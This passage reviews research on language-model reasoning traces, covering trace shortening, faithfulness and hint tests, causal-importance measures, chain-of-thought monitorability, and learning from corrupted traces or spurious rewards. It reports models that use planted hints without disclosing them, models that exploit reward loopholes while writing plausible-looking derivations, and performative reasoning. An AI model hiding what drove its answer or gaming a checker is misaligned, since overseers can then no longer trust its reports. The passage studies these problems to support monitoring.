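Traces can also shrink when the reward has no term for length. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on graduate-level problems in wireless signal processing. The reward depended on the final answers, which the model had to put in a marked box. Sun compared GRPO with two variants, GSPO and GMPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update. Sun ran each algorithm twice, once from the base model and once from a version fine-tuned on worked solutions.

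| Reinforcement learning | Starting from the base model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4%, 907 tokens | 28.8%, 604 tokens |
| GRPO | 34.5%, 668 tokens | 34.4%, 600 tokens |
| GMPO | 34.6%, 396 tokens | 39.1%, 259 tokens |
| GSPO | 34.9%, 279 tokens | 37.8%, 244 tokens |

When training started from the base model, all three algorithms scored within three questions of one another on an 800-question test, but GSPO's responses were less than half as long as GRPO's. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the two variants gave shorter responses and were more accurate. Sun describes this as a possible shortcut, in which the model learns to give the answer with little reasoning because only the answer earns a reward. A 244-token response still has room for a brief derivation, so the reasoning didn't disappear altogether.

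Sun conjectures that GSPO and GMPO implicitly penalise long responses, but the formulas don't clearly support this. At the start of each update, before the model has moved away from the one that wrote the responses, GRPO, GSPO and GMPO all divide a token's weight by response length in the same way. The runs also differed in the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had a coefficient of 0.01 for GRPO, 0.001 for GMPO and zero for GSPO. For both starting models, the weaker this penalty was, the shorter the responses became. Training also cut responses off at 768 tokens and gave no reward to those without a boxed answer, which pushed a base model that averaged 907 tokens towards shorter responses. A plausible alternative is that the limit rewarded brevity in every run and the KL penalty determined how much each model could shorten its responses. Rerunning the three algorithms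 with the same KL coefficient would test this.

### What shorter traces lose

A shorter trace is easier to read if training has removed repetition, such as the "but wait" loops in the Cantonese model, but harder to follow if training has removed steps. A per-token penalty doesn't distinguish between the two, because it penalizes a pointless second check as much as a sentence of the same length that explains a symbol. In the train example, a trace that counts 2 hours 10 minutes to 17:00 and then adds 25 minutes shows where any mistake occurred. If the trace is only "3 hours 35 minutes", a reader can see that the answer is wrong but not why. Sun makes the same point about the shortened traces, which saved tokens but made errors harder to audit and diagnose. Other methods save tokens by stopping a trace as soon as the answer is readable from the model's internal activations, but this also leaves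 out the rest of the argument.

Shortening traces puts accuracy most at risk on hard problems. On AIME, the short-trace version of Kimi k1.5 scored 60.8% and the long-trace version 77.5%, a gap of 16.7 points. On the easier MATH-500, the gap was 1.6 points (94.6% against 96.2%), though the two versions also differed in training. ConCISE fits this pattern less well. With Qwen3-8B, it cut AIME traces by 29% without changing accuracy, but lost two points on MATH-500, where it cut nearly half the text. The amount of text a method removes seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the problems. CAT, which kept its accuracy, shortened the older model's traces by 34% on MATH-500 but by only 23% on AIME, where they still averaged nearly 10,000 tokens.

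## Whether the written reasoning is the computation behind the answer

CAT's shorter traces led to at least as many right answers as the longer ones, so some of the omitted text can't have contributed much. But a reader can't tell from a long trace which parts the answer depended on. A trace can also look like sound reasoning and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to distinguish four properties that a good trace seems to have all at once.

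A trace is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. It is causally important if the answer depends on it, so that cutting or changing the trace would change the answer. It is sufficient if an outside reader could work out the answer from the trace alone. Its steps can also be correct or incorrect, whatever part they played. These invented traces for the train question (14:50 to 17:25) show how the properties come apart:

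| What happens | Faithful | Causally important | Sufficient | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts 14:50 to 17:00 as 3 hours 10 minutes, adds 25 minutes and answers 3 hours 35 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model copies the answer from a key in the prompt and writes out the proper calculation without mentioning the key | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes "I already know this one", and it does | Yes | No | No | Yes |
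| The model writes "up to the hour first, then the rest" and needs this cue to get the answer right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user suggests 3 hours 35 minutes, and the model talks itself into it with a bad calculation that never mentions the suggestion | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the suggestion led the model to the calculation that produced its answer. A test that only removes the trace would not detect the suggestion's influence.

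### Planting hints and damaging traces

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it in their reasoning. Later researchers used the test to measure a disclosure rate. They ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its trace mentions the hint.

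The best-known figures for how often models acknowledge the hints they use come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports them as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards modestly increased disclosure before the gains levelled off. When that training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

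Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and found much higher disclosure rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7%. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the R1 model behind the service may have changed between the tests. With a second classifier, the average for the same responses was 82.6%. Disclosure rates depend so much on the hints and the judge that they are useful mainly for comparing results within the same test.

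Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as their own earlier answers. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers, and in none of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers. Young interprets the difference between traces and final answers as suppression, but final answers normally leave out most of the trace, so the difference needs no special explanation. The omission still matters to users who see only the final answer.

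*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests takes responses that didn't disclose a hint, replaces the whole trace with three dots, and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. By the definitions above, a changed answer shows causal importance. The calculation in the last row of the table could pass this test, although a reader wouldn't learn about the suggestion behind it.

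In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF, leaving the prompt unchanged. They cut the traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

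Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy either, which is evidence that the phrasing doesn't hide useful information. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also relied less on the trace for easier addition problems, because a model that can already answer a question has less need for written working.

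All these models had gone through RLHF. Lanham and colleagues suggest that base models might depend more on their own text, because pretraining teaches them to continue it plausibly, but they didn't test any. They also had no independent way to check how a model reached its answer. If the answer stays the same after they cut the trace, the model didn't need the missing part, but that part may still have accurately described how the model reached the answer.

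### Causal importance and sufficiency under RLVR

One might expect correctness rewards to tie the answer more closely to the trace, since a trace is rewarded only when it leads to a correct answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by measuring how verifiable and how causally important the reasoning was before and after RLVR.

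They calculate the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) from the model's probabilities for its own final answer. Let p(k) be the probability of that answer if the model has to respond after the first k tokens of its trace, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed here over two outcomes, giving that answer and not giving it. It equals the entropy (uncertainty) of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. It is zero when both distributions assign the answer the same probability, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

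Suppose the probabilities at four equally spaced points in the trace are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where the last point includes the full trace. The divergences from 0.9 are 0.368, 0.368, 0.102 and 0, so CIR is about 0.21. If the probability is 0.9 at every point, CIR is zero, because the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

The score also depends on which part of the trace is useful. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, CIR is only 0.09, even though the model needed the first part of the trace. A score close to zero is good evidence that the trace didn't matter, but a score of 0.1 could mean that the early part did.

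To measure sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the team deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. They then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. SR doesn't test correctness, since a complete but mistaken calculation could lead to the same wrong answer both times.

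Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked problems including geometry, matrix puzzles and board games. The model could follow instructions but hadn't been trained to write reasoning traces. After RLVR, causal importance had fallen on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. The effect on the traces varied by task, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

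In a geometry task, training led to traces with slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, and both measures rose. In a task about rotating, mirroring and cropping a matrix, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

To check whether the weak traces had been helping, the team trained the model again on the same tasks and made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, answering immediately was on average about 5 points more accurate than reasoning first. On the other tasks, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the CIR scores alone because it doesn't depend on where the useful part of a trace falls.

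This fits the gradient described earlier. When the answer doesn't depend on the trace, rewarding the answer doesn't change the trace in any consistent direction, so the reasoning can become vague without lowering the reward.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. They used eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and left the final answers out of the examples. These are approximate averages at the end of RLVR:

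| Example traces used for SFT | Causal importance (CIR) | Sufficiency (SR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without these examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The examples gave the model a way to solve the puzzles in writing, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Whether corrupted examples would have helped as much depends on what a model learns from a trace, which is a separate question.

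The second remedy needs no expert traces. It adds CIR or SR to the correctness reward:

reward = correctness + CIR, or reward = correctness + SR

Either addition raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into the trace, so the team also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. A model could also raise its CIR reward by answering badly whenever its trace is cut short, even if it had already computed the answer. The trained model's traces contained more task-specific steps, which makes this less likely to explain the whole CIR gain. Reading the answer from the model's internal activations would be a better check.

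The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and many of the puzzles turned out to need no written reasoning. Traces that don't affect the answer are easier to find under these conditions, so the experiments are a poor guide to how common such traces are in large models working on hard problems. They do show, for large models too, that a rise in accuracy after RLVR is not by itself evidence that the model relies on what it writes.

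### Reading the answer before the trace reveals it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of two much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The term describes a mismatch between text and activations and doesn't require intent.

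The team used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Probes that used only the latest token did little better than chance, so the team built one that learns which earlier tokens to weigh most heavily. The second method stopped the model and forced it to choose an answer. The third was a text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and identified the answer the model had reached, if any.

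On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's traces lagged noticeably behind its activations even on hard questions. The measure does not capture a constant gap in accuracy, because two curves that rise in parallel score zero however far apart they are.

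One MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% probability before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probability did not change.

Another question asks what a print command without brackets does in Python 3. The probe of R1's activations first predicted the output that the older Python 2 would give, and it put this answer at 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A system that stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 90% would have kept the wrong answer, so high internal confidence doesn't prove that the rest of a trace is useless.

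Such reversals must be fairly rare on MMLU, though, because when Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 at 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy but saved only 40% of the tokens. Kim and Kumar's claim that safety reasoning is a "rubber stamp" would need this kind of evidence from inside the model.

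Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that backtracking is more than a mannerism, though a model could easily learn to write "wait" just because successful traces contain it. They divided R1's MMLU traces into those where the probe stayed above 90% throughout and the rest. Sudden realizations, reconsiderations and changes of course made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief is too strong, because the rate in the confident traces was still nearly half the rate in the others.

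It is less clear whether the written reconsideration comes before or after the change of belief. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration within ten steps of a jump in the probe's output as at other times, which suggests that the text followed the change. R1 showed no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written reconsideration tended to come first, as if writing it had caused the change. These patterns shifted when the team used other window lengths and thresholds. Backtracking correlates with uncertainty, but a single "wait" doesn't show that the model's belief has just changed.

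### Step-by-step agreement

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (ICML 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues compared text and activations at every step for nine open models on seven benchmarks. They read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate states to show which tokens are most probable at that point. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and the answer as written once it appeared in the trace. Text and activations agree at a step if both have reached the answer or neither has. For example, if a model commits at step 3 of 10 and writes the answer at step 8, the text and activations disagree at steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%.

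Average agreement was 61.9%. It varied more between benchmarks than between models, and fell as low as 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning test. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. The largest type, at 58.0% of detections, consisted of steps during which the internal signal hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text written after the model has settled on its answer.

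Some of the support for this interpretation is circular. For example, the committed answer never changed during these steps, but the researchers had chosen them because the signal was steady. Two interventions are more informative. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps with other text, accuracy hardly changed. When they cut traces off at these steps, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut them off at random steps, as expected if the model had usually finished its work by then.

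The 61.9% figure is based on the correct answer, so a model that never reaches that answer, either in its activations or in writing, counts as agreeing at every step. Li and colleagues therefore also analysed right and wrong responses separately. The 30% threshold is also low, since a model could give two options 50% each and still count as committed. They got similar results with thresholds from 10% to 50%, but even 50% shows little commitment when only two answers are plausible.

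This may help explain a result that seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. In the five models for which Li and colleagues had scores without reasoning, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy more where agreement was lower (correlation −0.42). If reasoning raises accuracy, one would expect the answer to emerge gradually, as it did for R1 on GPQA-Diamond. The association depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was weaker and not statistically significant. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the view that models need their traces on hard tasks.

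The study also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Agreement barely changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion, mostly because of one benchmark. Among mismatches at 32 billion parameters, the share of steps with a steady signal fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share where activations and text strongly disagreed rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to spot idle text could miss these strong disagreements. The comparison doesn't show whether a reward caused the change, because the imitation models inherited both the effects of R1's reinforcement learning and its style.

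### Early confidence after training on a flawed reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer link to reward in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They trained small Qwen models with GRPO in settings with a deliberate flaw. In one mathematics setting, each question's number was also its answer. In another, the checking program accepted any answer divisible by 5. The team counted a response as a shortcut if it passed only because of the flaw, and tracked the model's confidence in its eventual answer through the trace.

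In shortcut responses, confidence was already high near the beginning, while in the others it rose gradually. Shortcuts were harder to detect from the traces themselves. The table compares two detectors for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics by F1 score, which penalises both missed shortcuts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Source of the shortcut | GPT-4o reading the trace | Confidence over the trace |
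|---|---|---|
| An expert's suggested answer in the prompt, no extra training | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RLVR with the answer hidden in the question number | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| RLVR with a checker that accepts multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

So a correctness reward with a loophole can train a model to choose its answer first and then write a plausible derivation. The confidence signal worked well partly because Zhang and colleagues used only challenging problems. On an easy recall question, a model can be confident from the start because it has already learned the answer, as R1 apparently had with "New World Order". A detector would have to account for each question's difficulty.

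### Whether more reinforcement learning makes traces harder to monitor

Reinforcement learning does not have to separate the trace from the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small reasoning models during RLVR with sound rewards and found that their traces often became more informative, although nobody had rewarded this.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The trace only has to contain enough clues for a monitor to detect something of interest, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. Xiong and colleagues calculate their score by multiplying the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced responses that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced responses and clears 90% of the uninfluenced ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every response scores zero because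 it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early, and its size depended on the training data. With instruction-following tasks, the average monitorability score rose by up to 0.17 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.03 in the next 500. With mathematics, it rose by up to 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its monitorability score on science questions. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training to a model trained on everything else raised its peak score from 0.542 to 0.639. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

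As monitorability rose, the models' responses became less varied, and both the trace and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer's attention to the trace tended to fall. A model that attends closely to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint it finds there, which raises the score whether or not the answer follows from the trace.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ran a second test. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. The two tests mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they agreed less consistently outside mathematics.

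They also found that traces were less monitorable on harder test questions, which looks like the opposite of the result for R1, but the two studies measured different things. *Reasoning Theater* measured when an answer becomes readable in a model working without help. Xiong and colleagues planted hints, which a model would be more likely to use when it can't solve the problem itself. Hard questions can therefore make the trace more necessary for reaching an answer and also make the model more likely to use a hint without disclosing it.

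OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides evidence from much larger training runs. It introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some follow the hint test, some check whether a monitor can tell which steps a model must have taken, and some require it to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, a monitor given the trace did much better than one given only actions and final answers. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low on a test of sycophancy based on ethical dilemmas.

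In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose during the first steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially damage monitorability, but warns that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs could have a different effect. The possible causes of harm it lists include limits on reasoning length, random drift during training, and indirect pressure from rewards on the answer (the spillover described earlier).

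OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Xiong and colleagues found that raising the length limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. These findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible because OpenAI varied how much effort a finished model spent on a question, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much text a model could write during training. A higher limit during training may lead to looser reasoning, even if a finished model reveals more when it has more time.

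A larger network can do more computation inside each token, so it may need to write less down. OpenAI trained models of increasing size and found that, at equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and at least one was well off the trend.

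## Whether models learn to reason or learn how reasoning looks

Monitorability scores describe how much a finished trace reveals. They leave open what a model has learned when training changes its traces. If "wait" and "let me check" become more common, the model may have become better at noticing mistakes, or it may only have learned that successful traces contain those words. The sceptical argument has three steps:

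1. A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't tell sound reasoning from text that resembles it.
2. Traces that lead to correct answers share surface features, such as their opening words and their expressions of doubt, and these are easy to learn.
3. Training may therefore teach a model the features without the skill that usually goes with them.

The first premise is true of RLVR by design, and Yu and colleagues found that accuracy can rise while the answer comes to depend less on the trace. But the conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because a correctness reward doesn't consistently encourage phrases that are useless for reaching the right answer. SFT has no such filter, so the model copies useless phrases along with useful ones.

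RLVR also raises accuracy on problems outside the training data, which a purely cosmetic change couldn't do. The extra accuracy could have several sources, and they predict different things:

| Source of the extra accuracy | If researchers impose the trained model's style on the base model | If the base model gets many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The style itself, which prompts better answers | Most of the gain appears | It catches up |
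| Better use of skills from pretraining | Part of the gain appears, at most | It catches up |
| New skills | Little of the gain appears | Some problems stay out of reach |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Giving a base model the trained model's habits

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base without SFT, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

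Training also changed the model's style. In 16 responses to the same problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model wrote 3.2 and typically started with "Alright, I have this problem". The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long.

To find out which differences mattered, the team imposed them one at a time on the base model as it generated text, without further training. The last column shows how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered.

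| Change to the base model | Accuracy on AIME | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Sharper probabilities at selected positions | 9.8% | None |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright, I" as the first words | 11.6% | 17% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | None |
| "Alright", then the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
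| The trained model's favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |

Sharpening tests whether reinforcement learning just makes a model favour responses that were already likely. The method, power sampling, raises each response's probability to the fourth power and rescales, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did no better than always picking the most probable token. However, 22% of AIME responses had no final answer with sharpening, against 12% with ordinary sampling, so a better sampling method might recover more of the gain.

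A single opening word, "Alright", recovers a third of the gain, which is good evidence that style can matter. The word may steer the model towards the kind of pretraining text in which people work patiently through problems. But the 35% figure is shaky, because the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and adding "I" after "Alright" halved the apparent benefit.

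The rule for "Wait" did harm by inserting the word whenever the base model started a section heading straight after a formula. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly that often. A forced "Wait" can interrupt a calculation that was going well, so the word's benefit must depend on where it falls and what follows it.

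Borrowing the trained model's choices worked far better. The base model writes as usual unless the trained model favours a different next token, in which case the trained model's favourite replaces the base model's. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions and recovered nearly the whole gain. The paper's subtitle calls them "a few decisions", but 4% of a 6,200-token response is about 250 decisions, and the trained model has to read everything written so far to make them. The result also depends on which tokens are used at those positions. Starting from the same "Alright", using the base model's own favourite tokens at points of disagreement added 1.5 points, while using the trained model's added 5.2.

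Most of the borrowed tokens look unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of about 9,100 visible replacements, 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were opening or reflection words. But one reflection word could matter more than many paraphrases. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405, and the trained model supplied a "Wait" that led into a check for double counting. The team suggests, but has not run, a test that would keep only the reflection words, at the positions the trained model would choose, and compare the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

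The base model's uncertainty also seems to indicate where the difficult choices are. Training changed the probabilities most at positions where the base model was already unsure, and a classifier that saw only the base model's confidence could identify those positions with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

### Learning from wrong and scrambled traces

If training teaches only what reasoning looks like, examples that look right but have the wrong content should work as well as correct ones. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from another reasoning model, damaging the traces in a different way each time, and averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

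| Example traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| All reflection words removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

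Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The ordering results support the claim about structure, because shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning even though each step was left intact.

The claim about content goes too far. The model was useless when every digit in its training traces was random, so it needed some correct arithmetic to learn from. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain a single mistake among dozens of sound steps. Inserting steps from other problems changes the content as well as the structure. The small differences are noisy, since removing 20% of the reflection words gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them.

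Models trained on the damaged traces did learn how reasoning looks without learning to reason. After training on shuffled steps, the model opened over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used reflection words 45 times as often as before fine-tuning but scored three points lower. So the sceptic's conclusion is correct for these models, which learned by imitation, without rewards for correct answers.

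Reflection can also improve later learning from a reward. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Under the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

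Before reward training, the Qwen model already checked results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than the Llama model. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on traces that showed these behaviours, and it then learned as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when every example trace reached a wrong solution. When the traces were empty or filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, it scored 30–35%, so longer output alone doesn't explain the improvement.

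Wrong solutions can still teach a model something useful. A trace that computes 8 × 35 = 280, rejects the result as too high and moves on contains a correct check, even if it never reaches the answer. The examples gave Llama a way to search, and the correctness reward later reinforced the searches that succeeded. During that training, backtracking and checking became more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became rarer. A reward that reinforced any text resembling reasoning would not have favoured some of these behaviours over others in this way.

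Qwen's wording changed in a similar way during training. At first it wrote out its checks, as in the 280 example. Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without writing any evaluation. Counting reflection words is a poor way to measure reflection, because Qwen kept searching after it stopped using reflective language, and the damaged traces left that language in place without the search.

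### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and gave models traces from other problems. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps still to go. Because every line of a trace has an exact meaning, a program can check whether the search was valid, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

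For the "swapped" models, the team shuffled the traces between problems, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the type used in training, before and after GRPO with a reward for correct paths.

| Mazes and example traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among these | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
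| Mazes without loops, no traces | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81% | 89.1% | 43% |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Irrelevant traces helped at least as much as correct ones. A swapped trace contained no information about where the walls of the model's own maze were, so its benefit didn't come from the search it appeared to record. With randomly placed walls, GRPO also raised the share of correct paths while the share of valid traces fell by almost half. One illegal move makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid, so the fall doesn't mean that the searches became nonsense.

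These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose model got worse when its examples contained steps from other problems. One difference is that each swapped maze trace is coherent from beginning to end, while Li's inserted steps don't fit together. Another is that none of the half a million maze examples had a trace describing its own maze, so the model could learn to ignore the traces' meaning and use the extra tokens in some other way. A model that sometimes gets a relevant trace can't simply ignore it, and a further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues fits this explanation. When they swapped only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%.

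Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, gave broadly similar results. Still, mazes with a fixed notation differ greatly from mathematics in English, where a pretrained model has already learned what the words mean. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from producing a trace even if it doesn't follow it. The probes and truncation tests described earlier are better evidence of how often large reasoning models do this.

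### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Researchers have scrambled rewards as well as reasoning traces. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

| Response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
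| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of the measured ability already. Random updates should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues later traced the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 5% can rise only to 6% before clipping applies. For a token at 90%, the ceiling would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits how far the likeliest tokens fall but not how far they rise, so random rewards can strengthen the model's strongest habits.

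In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of those habits was to write Python code in the trace, even though the model couldn't run it. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. At those rates, a model that always wrote code would score 60.9%, an improvement of 11.5 points. Writing code more often therefore accounts for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, unless responses with code also became more accurate.

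The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse under random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points when it was trained with rewards other than correct labels.

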